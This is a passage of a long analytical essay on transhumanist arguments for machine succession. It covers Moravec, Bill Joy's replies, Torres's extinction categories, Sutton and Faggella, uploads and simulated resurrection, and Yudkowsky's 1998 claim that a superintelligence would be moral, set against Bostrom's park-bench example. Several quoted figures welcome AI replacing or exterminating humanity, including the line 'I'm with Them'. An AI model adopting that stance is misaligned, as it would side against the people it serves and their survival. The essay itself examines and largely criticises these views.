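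This is a good argument against preferring biological heirs only because they are biological. If people value their children for their curiosity and kindness, it is hard to see why it should matter what the children are made of. But ordinary succession differs from the kind Moravec describes in ways that parents care about.

Parents expect to die of old age whatever their children do. An unsigned message to the Extropians list in March 2000 tries to get around this difference. It suggests that most people would not say parents should fight "tooth and nail" to stop their children from shoving them off the earth prematurely. But surely most people would say they should, because a mother whose grown son tries to kill her may defend herself, and nobody thinks worse of her as a parent.

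The machines would also displace people's biological children. A woman content to die and leave the world to her daughter has no reason to be content if something else takes it from both of them. Moravec pictured all of humanity as one elderly parent, but some of its members are always infants.

In the unsigned message, the writer attributed the wish to resist to "mindless genetic programming". But parental love has the same origin. Someone who appeals to people's evolved attachment to their children cannot dismiss their wish to stay alive on the grounds that it evolved.

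Another question was whether the machines would be conscious. The philosopher John Searle, in a conversation that Joy overheard, insisted that robots could not be. If he was right, humanity would be leaving the world to something more like a library than a child, and would have no reason to make way for it. Moravec replied to such doubts that if a robot says it is conscious and seems conscious, nobody can prove that it isn't. But people deciding whether to hand over the world would want positive evidence that the machines were conscious.

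### From accepting succession to helping it along

Even if Moravec could answer all these objections, he would have shown only that human disappearance need not be a tragedy. He also wanted people to make way for their machine descendants. That is a stronger claim, because people are not obliged to give up their place just because their successors would do well.

Moravec sometimes filled the gap by saying that nobody could stop the process. He told Platt that people like him had a little influence, but were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". Inevitability may be a reason to prepare for the change, but it doesn't make the change good. Platt asked about the rights of people who did not welcome it. Moravec first answered that they would get used to it, and then that the free market would offer the change without forcing it on anyone. He said people would choose to buy a cleaning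 robot, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious, and then a more intelligent one that explains to its owners why they should not do what they want.

In Moravec's market, customers would consent to each robot they bought, but never to the end of the species. Someone who refused every robot in the series would meet the same end as someone who bought them all.

Critics outside the transhumanist movement were appalled. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" about Moravec's ideas in a review essay. Vernor Vinge said that Moravec went beyond the wildest extremes of other technological optimists, but quickly added that he meant it as praise.

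In an exchange reproduced by Goertzel, someone tells Moravec that he would not compare failed lines of reptiles to people at the bottom of society. "But I would," Moravec replies. He seems to have thought that losing a competition showed that any loser's time was over. On that principle, the winners would deserve the future even if they were not humanity's children, and calling them children only makes the result easier to accept.

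### Joy's essay and the replies

Joy was an unlikely opponent of technology. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had earlier worked on the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In the autumn of 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him predict that people would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil then gave him part of a forthcoming book, which quoted a warning by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, that people might drift into depending on machines so heavily that turning the machines off would amount to suicide. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered him criminally insane but could not dismiss his reasoning, and found Moravec's *Robot* "surprisingly supportive" of it.

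Most of Joy's essay, which *Wired* published in April 2000, concerns self-replication. Robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines might all make copies of themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. The new technologies might also require only knowledge, rather than the rare materials and closely guarded information that nuclear weapons had required, so a small group or even one person could use them to cause enormous destruction. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30 per cent.

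He spent much less time on the idea of inheritance. He doubted that people who downloaded themselves into machines would still be themselves, or even human. He thought it far more likely that a robot's existence would not be like a human one in any sense people understand, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children". As an engineer, he had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable without fully succeeding, and he thought that people who had so much trouble with relatively simple things had no business designing a "replacement species".

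Joy's denial of kinship between humans and machines is a weak reply to Moravec, because Joy didn't say what would make a machine a child. His doubts about engineering are a stronger objection. Moravec's machines would share human goals only if their designers managed to pass those goals on, and Joy knew how often programs do things their programmers didn't intend.

Danny Hillis, who had built one of the first massively parallel supercomputers, told Joy that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, which was much the same answer that Moravec had given Platt. Joy was not reassured, and he proposed relinquishment, giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The United States had already abandoned biological weapons unilaterally, and treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy admitted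 that inspectors would find commercial technologies harder to police and that companies and individuals would resist the loss of privacy.

Max More answered for the Extropians in May 2000 with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, which accuses Joy of ignoring earlier work on the subject and calls his thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic. A press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), adds that giving up these technologies would be unethical and would not promote human survival. Kurzweil also opposed giving up whole fields such as nanotechnology. He conceded that biotechnology might let a college laboratory make a dangerous pathogen, but noted that it had also produced human insulin and better treatments for AIDS.

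These replies deal with Joy's policy, but members of the Extropians list were more interested in what he was trying to save. In the unsigned message, a poster who had not yet read the essay distinguished the end of "humanity as we know it" from the end of any intelligence resembling humans. Extropians would oppose grey goo or a biological accident that killed everyone, but they could accept humanity becoming entirely nonbiological, which many people would consider no better than extinction. Moravec went further and did not mind if no present-day human survived in any form.

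Finney returned to Joy's essay in November 2000 because its title puzzled him. He observed that humans wiped out the dodo, but nobody would describe this by saying that the future did not need the dodo. He thought the phrase made better sense if machines could carry on humanity's legacy without biological humans, yet Joy "never actually makes this point". Joy denied that robots would be our children but, as Finney noticed, did not consider whether they could still carry on human work, as students carry on the work of an unrelated teacher.

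### Torres's three positions

Émile Torres returned to these questions in a 2025 article on extinction by artificial superintelligence. Alongside the equivalence and further-loss views, Torres describes pro-extinctionism, the view that humanity's absence would be better than its continued existence. Most pro-extinctionists oppose killing anyone to bring about extinction.

Torres imagines several ways a superintelligence might end humanity. It might attack people with drones or engineered diseases, kill everyone instantly and painlessly without warning, or use good philosophical arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children.

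| Position | Violent attack | Instant, painless death | Persuasion to have no children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and the deaths | Very bad if death harms the person who dies | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Terrible, and the lost future makes it worse | Very bad, because the future is still lost | Very bad for the same reason |
| Pro-extinctionist | The killing is terrible, but the empty world is an improvement | Most would still object to the killing | Very good |

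Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for a further-loss view. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone, and claimed that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. The surviving one per cent could rebuild civilisation and have descendants. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people would live in the future if the population stayed at about five billion, people lived for a hundred years and humanity lasted ten million years.

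Pro-extinctionists do not consider the absence of all those people a loss. David Benatar argues that existence contains both pleasure and pain, that the absence of pain is good, and that the absence of pleasure is not bad when nobody exists to miss it. He wants humanity to end through childlessness and opposes killing. The Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group that Torres cites as an exception, has called for exterminating humanity with engineered viruses for the sake of the biosphere.

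Torres's categories separate two endings that Moravec treated as nearly the same. In his synopsis of *Robot*, people enjoy a long retirement and then "fade away". An equivalence theorist would have little objection to this if nobody hastened it. In the ending he described to Platt, machines from space carry out a "swift and painless" takeover of the Earth. Most equivalence theorists would call this a massacre, because the victims would still lose the years they would otherwise have lived.

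### Torres's charge

A further-loss theorist has to decide whose absence counts as a loss. In 2013 Nick Bostrom defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. A superintelligence built on Earth would fit that definition, so if it killed every *Homo sapiens*, humanity in Bostrom's sense would still exist. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones.

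Torres objects that such definitions count outcomes as survival that most people would call extinction. Two people can agree that humanity must not go extinct while one is trying to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other is working to replace it. Torres therefore suggests that some versions of transhumanism and of longtermism, the view that gives great moral weight to the far future, could be classed as pro-extinctionist.

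Finney's 2001 message contains part of a reply. The dispute doesn't really depend on how a word is defined, because transhumanists can call the outcome the extinction of *Homo sapiens* and still ask why it would be bad for different descendants to take over. Defining humanity broadly also doesn't excuse murder. Torres accepts that it would be a horrible catastrophe if a superintelligence killed eight billion people, even if humanity in the broader sense survived.

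Torres's own position strengthens this reply. Torres is, with some qualifications, an equivalence theorist, and a strict equivalence theorist has no objection to a world without *Homo sapiens* if everyone left it willingly. Someone who thinks an empty world would be no loss can hardly object, on that ground alone, to a world full of machines. The remaining complaint, about candour, is fair, because most people who hear that an organisation wants to prevent human extinction will assume it wants humans to survive.

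### Present-day defenders

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from reward, is the best-known scientist to defend machine succession in recent years. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he quoted Moravec's advice about bowing out. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, he argued that succession, either to AI or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable. He reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity or can decide how the world should run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

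Sutton argues that nobody will stop the succession because there is no common authority, where Vinge gave competition as the reason. This argument shows only that succession will happen, and only if the most intelligent beings end up with the most power. To show that people should welcome it, Sutton relies on Moravec's comparison of the machines to offspring. People can choose to see them that way and take pride in them, or see them as strangers and be horrified, and Sutton prefers pride. But if this is only a choice of attitude, a person who chooses horror has made no mistake.

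Daniel Faggella, an American writer and entrepreneur, calls for a "worthy successor", a phrase Moravec had used thirty years earlier. Faggella uses it in a more demanding sense, to mean a successor so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life in humanity's place. He thinks it would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and forms of value. He held a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025.

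This argument is new because it is based on what the machines are, not where they came from. It avoids most of the problems with comparing machines to children, but it loses the reassurance that the comparison offered. A machine that had learned everything it knew from people would fail Faggella's test if it felt nothing, and a conscious machine from another planet could pass even if it had no connection to humanity.

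## Human information inside a post-biological ecology

Some early transhumanists took comfort in the thought that machines that grew out of human culture would at least begin with its records, while a conscious machine from another planet would have no reason to know that people had ever existed. They imagined a post-biological ecology, a world where most activity takes place among competing and cooperating machine minds instead of biological life, and they expected much of humanity to remain in it as information. Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge and Alexander Chislenko each described such a world, but they differed on how much of a person would last in it.

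### "Pigs in Cyberspace"

Moravec wrote *Pigs in Cyberspace* in May 1992 for a talk to librarians. *Extropy* printed it in March 1993, the same month he spoke at the NASA symposium where Vinge gave his talk on the Singularity. The title, in which the pigs are human minds, plays on the Muppets' "Pigs in Space".

The essay begins with robots colonising space. At first they spread over empty territory. Once they have neighbours on every side, they can grow only by making better use of the matter they already hold, so they turn spare bulk into computing elements and then make those elements smaller and faster. Eventually all activity in the inhabited universe is meaningful computation, which Moravec called a cyberspace.

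He then estimated how many people such a place could hold.

| What the successors store | How Moravec reached the figure | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | His own estimate of the upper limit | 10¹⁵ |
| A brain with its body and surroundings | A thousand times as much | 10¹⁸ |
| A city of a million people | A million times as much again | 10²⁴ |
| Everything the solar system could hold | 10⁵⁶ atoms, with 100 atoms for each bit | 10⁵⁴ |

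Dividing 10⁵⁴ by 10²⁴ gives 10³⁰ cities, or 10³⁶ people, in a single solar system, whereas the visible universe has only about 10²² stars. Moravec then multiplied by the 10¹¹ stars in a galaxy and the 10¹¹ galaxies in the visible universe to get 10⁵¹ cities, although his figures give 10⁵².

Nobody knows how many bits a mind needs, but even if Moravec's guess was a hundred thousand times too low, the solar system would still have room for 10²⁵ cities. He was also cautious about density. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein had calculated an upper limit on the information that matter can hold, which allows about a million bits in a hydrogen atom, where Moravec assumed a hundredth of a bit. The figures leave out the processing that minds need to think. They also depend on dismantling the Sun, which contains nearly all of the solar system's atoms.

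In *The Senses Have No Future*, a 1997 talk in Bonn later republished by KurzweilAI, Moravec estimated that storing the entire human population of the time and its surroundings would take 10²⁸ bits. At a hundred atoms per bit, this would fit in about twenty tonnes of carbon. Humanity's machine successors could store everyone using one part in 10²⁶ of the solar system's capacity. Moravec had told Platt that preserving people in this way would "cost them very little", which is true of the storage if these figures are right.

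People who wanted to live independently in the cyberspace would have to support themselves. Moravec pictured a free market in which minds trade the products of their work for memory and processing time. Some convert raw matter into more cyberspace, while others sell better computer designs or programs that customers can add to their own minds. The market also has agents, banks and artists. Minds that cannot cover their costs shrink and disappear, or merge with other ventures, much as companies do.

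An upload would do badly in this market because it would need a simulated body and surroundings. Moravec thought a human mind couldn't do without them, since people begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours in a sensory-deprivation tank. An upload would also have to translate everything it dealt with into pictures and then interpret them. Other programs might appear to it as animals or demons, and its accounts as piles of gold. Moravec compared such a mind to a diver in a heavy suit among dolphins. By his figures, a body and its surroundings take up a thousand times as much memory as a brain. Uploads could reduce the memory they each need by sharing surroundings, but an AI would need no memory for a body or surroundings at all.

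Moravec expected uploads to economise in stages. They would first replace the simulated body, and the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, with a simpler program that represents only the details they notice. The world would still seem to have colours, smells and faces. The uploads would still be slower than the AIs, so they would next replace some of their inner mental processes with programs bought from the AIs. After enough purchases, nothing would remain of the way a person thinks. The resulting mind might be wonderful, he wrote, but it "could in no sense be considered any longer human". In 1992 he described these steps as a temptation with a strong economic incentive, but in Bonn he said that most uploads would be compelled to begin them.

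The audience at the NASA symposium questioned Moravec's premises, according to workshop notes attached to a copy of his essay. Moravec thought the machines would compete because people would have designed their ancestors to win in the marketplace. Some in the audience asked whether minds that were beyond human comprehension, or practically immortal, would keep that instinct. Others wondered whether a vast collective mind might slow down like a bureaucracy, or whether the machines might become addicted to artificial pleasures and stop bothering anyone. These questions matter because the pressure on uploads comes entirely from competition, so people could keep their simulated bodies if the machines stopped competing.

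At the workshop, Moravec also described a bargain in which the machines would take all the matter of the Earth, including human bodies, and give people an improved simulated world in return. But he thought people there would face the same pressure to strip themselves down, and concluded that humans could not exist in such an environment. He suggested that pockets of human life might instead survive in a universe dominated by machines.

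### Bringing back the dead

In the last part of the essay, Moravec brings humans back as memories. The great minds' concerns would be as far above ours as ours are above those of bacteria. But people sometimes think about bacteria, even a particular one under a microscope, and a great mind might likewise think about a particular person from the past. If it recalled her body, thoughts and feelings in enough detail, she would be "as alive there as anywhere". Such minds could replay all of human history many times over with a tiny fraction of their effort, sometimes accurately and sometimes with invented changes.

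Moravec concluded that the present moment is almost certainly a replay. If there will be 999 replays of this moment, and nobody inside can tell a replay from the original, then a person living through it has one chance in a thousand of being in the original. Moravec expected far more replays than that. In Platt's summary, the human race is already extinct and the world is an advanced version of the computer game *SimCity*.

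Platt (2007), in *Hans Moravec on living inside a simulation*, claimed that Nick Bostrom's simulation argument was the same idea as Moravec's. The statistical reasoning is very similar, but Moravec assumed that civilisations would be interested in running such simulations, while Bostrom left open the possibilities that they lose interest or die out before they can run them.

The successors would also need information about the people they were recalling. People alive when the machines arrived would be the easiest to recall. In his Bonn talk, Moravec imagined the cyberspace expanding at nearly the speed of light and "memorizing the old universe as it consumes it". The inhabitants of a planet in its path might carry on as simulations without noticing any change. The dead would be much harder to recover. In *Mind Children*, he had suggested that future archaeologists could reconstruct them "in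 near-perfect detail" from DNA, films, handwriting, medical records and the memories of acquaintances, using instruments able to measure buried objects atom by atom.

A writer for The New Atlantis called this preposterous. The record of even a famous life has enormous gaps, so a simulated Isaac Newton would be closer to a caricature, and his simulated mother almost pure guesswork. Most of what survives also shows a person only from the outside. A cinema ticket may prove that someone went to a film, but not why she went or what she thought of it, and her emails contain only what she wanted other people to read.

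A contributor to a later forum discussion, *resurrecting all humans ever lived as a technical problem*, estimates that about 10¹¹ bits would specify a mind so closely that any remaining error was no bigger than a person's normal variation from day to day. Suppose the successors recover 99 per cent of those bits and have no way to infer the others. With a billion bits missing, two to the power of a billion different people would fit the evidence. The successors would have to run every candidate to be sure of including the right one, but a solar system with room for 10³⁶ people could cover every combination of only about 120 missing bits. The whole visible universe could cover fewer than 200.

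The successors could use their knowledge of human nature to fill in many of the gaps, but they would be filling them with what is typical of people and would still lack whatever was peculiar to the woman who died. The same contributor thinks that DNA and a history of social media posts might allow a fairly close reconstruction of people living now, but that anyone cremated before the computer age "is gone for good". If so, most of the people in Moravec's replays of history would be new people who shared only a name with the originals.

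### Bacteria and companies

Vinge was more hopeful about what might happen to the losers in a posthuman world. In a short essay for the 1996 British national science fiction convention, he wrote that people usually imagine evolution too narrowly, as one creature succeeding at another's expense and the loser dying. He added the essay to his replies in Robin Hanson's 1998 symposium as one possible picture of life after the Singularity.

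Bacteria pass genes directly to one another, even between very different types, so a useful gene can outlast the bacterium that first carried it, and a strain that loses to another may still contribute genes to the winner. Vinge compared the bacterial kingdom to a library of solutions built up over four billion years. Bacteria draw on that library when they become resistant to a new antibiotic. Bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen disappeared from the open surface of the Earth almost two billion years ago, when oxygen filled the air, but they still live in places the air does not reach.

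His other model was the business corporation. Companies compete and many fail, but few people die as a result, and other companies can still use what the failed ones learned. Companies also grow, shrink and merge with little concern over where one ends and another begins.

Vinge imagined a posthuman network with billions of nodes, many of them more intelligent than any human. Minds might combine into an enormous one to solve a hard problem, then split into smaller ones, perhaps human-sized, for jobs that required moving around. Minds that lost out would still take part in whatever came next. He admitted that such a world would be frightening, because it undermines the idea of a persistent self, but he thought it need not be a cruel world or one of "cold extinction".

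Both comparisons show that information can survive a defeat, but they give less reason to think that individuals would. When penicillin kills a bacterium, a neighbour may pick up some of its genes, but the bacterium is still dead. Employees survive a bankruptcy because they have bodies and lives outside the firm. A mind that existed only in the network would have no life outside it. If another mind took over its useful parts and discarded the rest, the original mind would no longer exist, like the bankrupt firm.

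Competition would also determine which information lasted. Antibiotic resistance genes spread because they are useful. A posthuman mind might keep a mathematician's best proof for the same reason and discard her memories of her children. Bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen are a better precedent for human survival, because they are still alive as whole organisms, although they are confined to places like mud. Moravec's scattered pockets of humans would be in a similar position.

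Eugene Leitl expected more conflict in the network than Vinge did. In December 1999 he told the Extropians list that patterns of information would copy themselves much faster than anyone could supply hardware for them, so conflicts would begin early. He predicted cooperation, but also "lots" of predation.

### Chislenko's infomorphs

In *Networking in the Mind Age*, Chislenko doubted that the future would contain separate robots at all. He started from Moravec's forecasts and added that robots could share what they learned. A robot that slipped on a banana peel could report the accident to a nearby knowledge processor, which would combine the report with those from other robots and send all of them a general rule. A household robot that heard a joke in ancient Greek could ask a remote language expert for a translation and a witty reply. Chislenko thought this would be so much more efficient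 than learning alone that machines would have to be networked.

He called the inhabitants of this world infomorphs, a word he took from Platt. An infomorph is a being made of information, spread over many machines and without a permanent body. It would not need an education, because it could copy whatever a teacher knew. It would also be hard to blame for anything. If a robot did something stupid, its owner might trace the cause to a temporary state of some experimental network, a culprit that was "non-material, distributed, and long gone".

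Infomorphs would inherit much of human engineering but perhaps little of human culture. Chislenko thought present cultures might leave no "functional heirs", because they depend too heavily on the peculiarities of human nature. The idea of a soul, for example, would make little sense to a being that could inspect and control every bit of itself. Human languages would also suit infomorphs badly, because so many prepositions refer to positions in space. Anyone who wanted to understand their world would have to change beyond recognition, and Chislenko warned that a person might not be able to enter it alive.

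Chislenko (1997) writes in *Technology as Extension of Human Functional Architecture* that someone free to replace every part of herself would keep only her general goals, and that even those would drift. An observer might still follow what he called a "teleological thread", a chain of systems in which each creates the next for some purpose. A family firm that began by making candles, moved into soap and now sells insurance is such a chain. Each generation had reasons for what it did, but the founder would not recognise the business. For a person this would be "death forward" many times over, and Chislenko suspected that the entities in the chain would not think of it as one identity. In the most distant future he could imagine, identities might dissolve completely into what present-day humans would see as "crazy functional soup".

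He still expected relations between people and machines to be mostly peaceful. He pointed out that many-celled organisms did not drive out single-celled ones and that cars did not eliminate pedestrians. But Vinge's bacteria are a counterexample, because other microbes drove them from the surface by giving off oxygen as waste. In November 1997 a member of the Extropians list worried about a similar accident, in which a posthuman's cleaning machines remove the entire biosphere. The member also mentioned a scenario of Leitl's in which posthumans decide that carbon-based life is too simple to be worth preserving outside virtual reality, or at all.

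### Four grades of persistence

In these scenarios, human information persists in four ways:

- Records of people remain, but nobody runs them as minds.
- Pieces of human minds become parts of other minds.
- Successors re-create whole people when they feel like it.
- Uploads go on living by their own choice.

Moravec saw value in keeping records even of other species. In *After Life*, he proposed uploading large-brained animals such as whales and elephants, and storing the genetic information of simpler organisms in databanks that would spread through the universe. The information would be safer there than on Earth, where genes and ideas often disappear when conditions change. But a database with the DNA of every frog species contains no living frogs. Similarly, an archive of everything people ever wrote would contain countless descriptions of grief, but nobody would be there to grieve or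 to read them.

Moravec later argued against this. In 1986 he had declined to pursue the thought that people might exist in a description that no machine runs, but he took it up in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (Moravec, 1998). He pointed out that the people inside a simulation would notice nothing if the computer ran it slowly, with interruptions, or in a completely different code. An outsider would just need a different table to translate the computer's states into events. But some table will translate any process into any events, so an observer with the right one could find a conscious mind in the jostling atoms of a rock. He concluded that every possible world is real to whoever lives in it, and that a computer or a book only lets outsiders look in.

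On this view, the people in an unread archive are alive, but they would be just as alive if the archive burned down, because their world never depended on it. Moravec's argument is therefore no reason to keep records. He also accepted some of the argument's moral consequences. He wrote that people who simulate individuals in agony are not necessarily more wicked than novelists with unhappy characters, since the suffering exists anyway and the author merely looks on. He thought cruelty to a person in the street was worse than cruelty in a game because its effects spread and nobody can undo them.

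Most people will take these consequences as a sign that the argument is wrong. If they are right, nobody survives as a record. Records may be very good for the successors who study them, and perhaps for the dead, if granting people's wish to be remembered can be good for them.

People whose memories and skills pass into other minds are a harder case. In May 2000 Hanson posted a passage to the Extropians list in which Moravec imagines temporary individuals made from "a communal pool of personality traits". People would still die, but Moravec thought death would lose its poignancy because someone who had dissolved into the pool could be temporarily reassembled. In *After Life* he had suggested labelling each memory with the body in which it was formed, so that people who merged would not confuse their memories. A mind could use these labels to gather a woman's memories again. Once other minds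 had edited the memories and dropped the labels, she would be as hard to recover as Newton.

Until someone reassembles her, it is hard to say that she has survived. Suppose a great mind contains her memory of her daughter's wedding, along with memories from ten thousand other people. It can remember the day as she saw it, but it need not love her daughter, and it has none of her plans. Similarly, a donor's kidney can keep working in someone else after the donor has died. Pooling her memories preserves more of her than transplanting a kidney would, because memories are closer to the self, but the benefit goes mainly to the minds that use what she knew.

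If simulated people can be conscious, a whole person re-created by the successors is alive. Whether she is the person who died depends on how accurate the copy is and whether the pattern view of identity is correct. Her belief that she is the same person would not settle the question, since an inaccurate copy would believe it too.

A person re-created by the successors might not have a good life. A faithful replay of history would include the plagues and the torture chambers, and the victims would suffer again each time the successors ran it. A kinder mind could leave those parts out, but the people inside would not get to choose. Moravec told Platt, with some amusement, that the machines could use data compression to remove whatever was redundant and unimportant, but he did not say who would decide what was important.

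Lack of consent can't be a decisive objection to re-creating people, since nobody consents to being born either. But parents lose their power over a child as she grows up, while a re-created person stays in the power of the successor that runs her. It can stop her life, alter it or restart it, and she may never know.

*You Only Live Twice*, a later paper on resurrection by simulation, proposes ways to deal with some of these problems. One is to blunt experiences selectively so that simulated people do not suffer. Another is that people who do not want resurrection "could be split, pro- and anti-life". Splitting would produce someone who was glad to be back, but it would not respect the original person's refusal. The paper also suggests that benevolent AIs could create astronomically more resurrections than hostile ones. That would improve the odds for a copy who did not know where she was,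 but it would not help the copies held by hostile AIs.

Hostile successors might have good reasons to preserve human information. After health workers eradicated smallpox, laboratories in the United States and Russia kept frozen samples of the virus because they were useful to people who never wanted it to spread again. A machine that wiped out humanity might store human minds for similar reasons, perhaps to learn how other biological species think before it met one. Leitl warned in December 1996 about machines "ready to chew up inhabited planets for breakfast", and such machines could still keep detailed records of what they destroyed.

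Uploads who continue by choice are in the best position. If the pattern view is true, they have survived, and they can judge for themselves whether their lives are good. But in Moravec's cyberspace they have to pay for their own memory and processing, so they gradually sell off whatever makes them human. He included banks in his market but never considered an upload who had saved enough to live on the interest. Without savings or some other protection, an upload who started out as a whole person would end up as an AI with a few human memories.

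The re-created people would not have to maintain their own bodies, because their patrons would do it for them. In the Bonn talk, Moravec described simulated beings as more secure than ever before, since they had become valued parts of powerful patrons. He then asked whether a human mind could escape from its small part in a patron's thoughts and live independently, and answered that it would probably have to become an AI to do so. The people who stayed most human in his future would therefore belong to somebody else, and would last as long as their owners found them interesting.

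## Whether greater intelligence brings better values

If people survive only as long as a vast machine mind takes an interest in them, their fate depends on what such minds care about. Moravec left that mostly to competition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, still a teenager in 1998, was more hopeful. He thought that a mind far more intelligent than any human would also be morally better, so people had no need to worry about its values. On this view, even the extermination of humanity would be acceptable, because a superintelligence would do it only if it was right. He later became one of the view's best-known opponents.

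### The argument of 1998

Yudkowsky made his case in a comment for Robin Hanson's symposium on the Singularity. He didn't number his premises, but the argument runs:

1. Moral questions have true answers, which do not depend on what anyone happens to want.
2. A superintelligence would be better than people at finding true answers, including these.
3. A mind that found the true moral answers would act on them.
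4. A superintelligence would therefore do what is right.
5. If it exterminated humanity, its victims would agree with its reasons if they were intelligent enough to follow them.

In the last step, he told his readers that if the "Post-Singularity Entities" killed them, it would be for reasons so compelling that, "if upgraded to PSE, you would helpfully commit ...". He did not know whether a Singularity would improve people or take them apart for their atoms. He hoped to balance the interests of both sides while he could, but his first loyalty was to the Singularity, and "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them". This loyalty follows from the argument, because anyone who accepts the first four steps and still sides with humanity is siding against what is right.

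Moravec had welcomed the machines as humanity's children. In Yudkowsky's argument, they need only be intelligent enough, whether or not they are related to us, resemble us or remember us.

The argument depends most on its third premise. The first two concern what is true and who can discover it, while the third concerns motivation, and Yudkowsky gave it little support. He wrote only that superintelligent minds were "more likely" than humans to be influenced by the ultimate good. Many people know they should give more to charity but don't, so being more likely than a human to act on moral knowledge is a low standard for a mind that could kill everyone.

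He also thought the machines would already have worked out any rational objection to their conduct. No doubt they would have, but a machine that did not care about morality could still ignore the objection.

In his reply, Vernor Vinge said he felt strong emotional sympathy with Yudkowsky's comment and should therefore be careful. He noted that Yudkowsky had presented the Singularity as both good and practically inevitable, and that many successful ideologies have said both things about themselves, whether or not the claims were true.

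### A bet on moral truth

Yudkowsky knew that his first premise might be false and that morality might instead be arbitrary, a product of evolution that varies with the observer. In that case, he admitted, "I could be suicidally wrong", although he added that immortality and godhood might be worth the risk. He went ahead because he thought rational goals, even hypothetical ones, should take precedence over arbitrary ones.

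Ten years later, he reconstructed the reasoning behind this in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). If life has no meaning, he had reasoned, every outcome has the same value, so a person deciding what to do can ignore this possibility. If life does have a meaning, humans need a superintelligence to find it, because they have argued about it for thousands of years without agreeing. In this argument, anyone who objects that the superintelligence would kill everyone must think either that killing everyone is right or that nothing is right, and neither belief is a reason not to build it.

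The step about meaninglessness is valid. If every choice leads to equally valuable results, that possibility gives no reason to prefer one choice over another. But the argument leaves out a third possibility.

| What is true about value | Result of building any superintelligence as fast as possible |
|---|---|
| Right and wrong exist, and every mind that understands them obeys them | Good, even if everyone dies |
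| Nothing matters | Neither better nor worse than any other result |
| Things matter, but a mind can understand this and not care | Probably a catastrophe |

The third row doesn't cancel out. Including it might not have settled the question for Yudkowsky, since he feared that nanotechnology weapons would kill everyone if superintelligence did not come first. But he would have had to weigh that danger against the one in the third row, which his argument allowed him to treat as zero.

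He also considered the old objection that nobody can derive an "ought" from pure logic, because an "ought" follows only from other "oughts". He replied that the same form of argument would prove that nothing exists, since every real thing comes from some other real thing. Since things do exist, he concluded, the argument must be flawed. That may be a fair reply to people who say that moral truth is impossible, but it gives no reason to expect a machine to obey such a truth.

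### Provisional goals

The same comment contains a proposal for making an AI safe. Yudkowsky thought fixed goals were dangerous because the meanings of the words in them could drift. Instructing an AI to serve humans does not protect people if "humans" can come to mean robots, or "serve" can come to mean exterminate.

He wanted to give the AI only provisional goals, which it would hold for as long as its reasoning supported them. An AI that did not yet know what was worth doing would have a reason to become more intelligent, because a more intelligent mind would be better at finding out. If its reasoning went wrong, the provisional goals would lose their support and the AI would become inert, whereas an AI with imposed goals would keep pursuing them.

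A train's brakes come on if the driver lets go of a handle, and this works because it does not rely on the driver's judgement. Yudkowsky's proposal is similar, but the AI would have to use the reasoning that had gone wrong to recognise that its goals no longer had any support.

### Park benches

Nick Bostrom, commenting in the same symposium, reached the opposite conclusion about motivation. He mainly wanted to challenge Vinge's claim that nobody can predict what will happen after the Singularity. He argued that a superintelligence would have great power to make the world match its values, and that its builders would choose those values. Anyone who could work out what the builders would want could therefore predict a good deal.

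This works only if the superintelligence keeps the values it receives. Bostrom thought it would, and considered it a mistake to expect every sufficiently intelligent being to revolt and adopt some worthier purpose. Even if humans tend to do this, which he doubted, a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. Its sole purpose might be to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He wrote that the only implausible thing about such a machine was that somebody would choose to build it.

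The example distinguishes the ability to achieve a result from caring which result is achieved. Bostrom later named this idea the orthogonality thesis, meaning that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The thesis is compatible with moral truths existing and with a machine knowing them. The bench-builder could understand moral philosophy better than anyone in history and still spend all its time building benches.

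### The track hypothesis

Bostrom built a general forecast on this, which he called the track hypothesis. He supposed that only a few values were likely to be influential when people created the first superintelligence. Each value defines an end state, the arrangement of matter that contains as much of that value as possible. If the ruling value is pleasure, for example, the end state is whatever arrangement holds the most pleasure. Once on the track towards an end state, events approach it inexorably, and the matter in every region the superintelligence colonises gradually takes that form.

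The idea was part of a larger project, "a philosophy whose aim is prediction", which Bostrom had proposed in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997). He admitted that knowing the direction of development might not reveal much about the outcome. For example, people might be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, or to imagine how that pleasure would feel.

The hypothesis depends on one value becoming dominant, which is unlikely if many powerful agents with different values compete, though Bostrom suspected that there might not be many. It also depends on the dominant agent wanting as much of what it values as possible. A superintelligence that wanted only ten thousand good benches would leave most of the universe alone.

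If the assumptions hold, the builders determine humanity's fate when they choose the machine's goals, perhaps long before anyone notices a problem. People survive only if the end state the machine is built to reach includes them. For example, a machine that made as many park benches as possible would leave no matter for people.

### The exchange of December 1998

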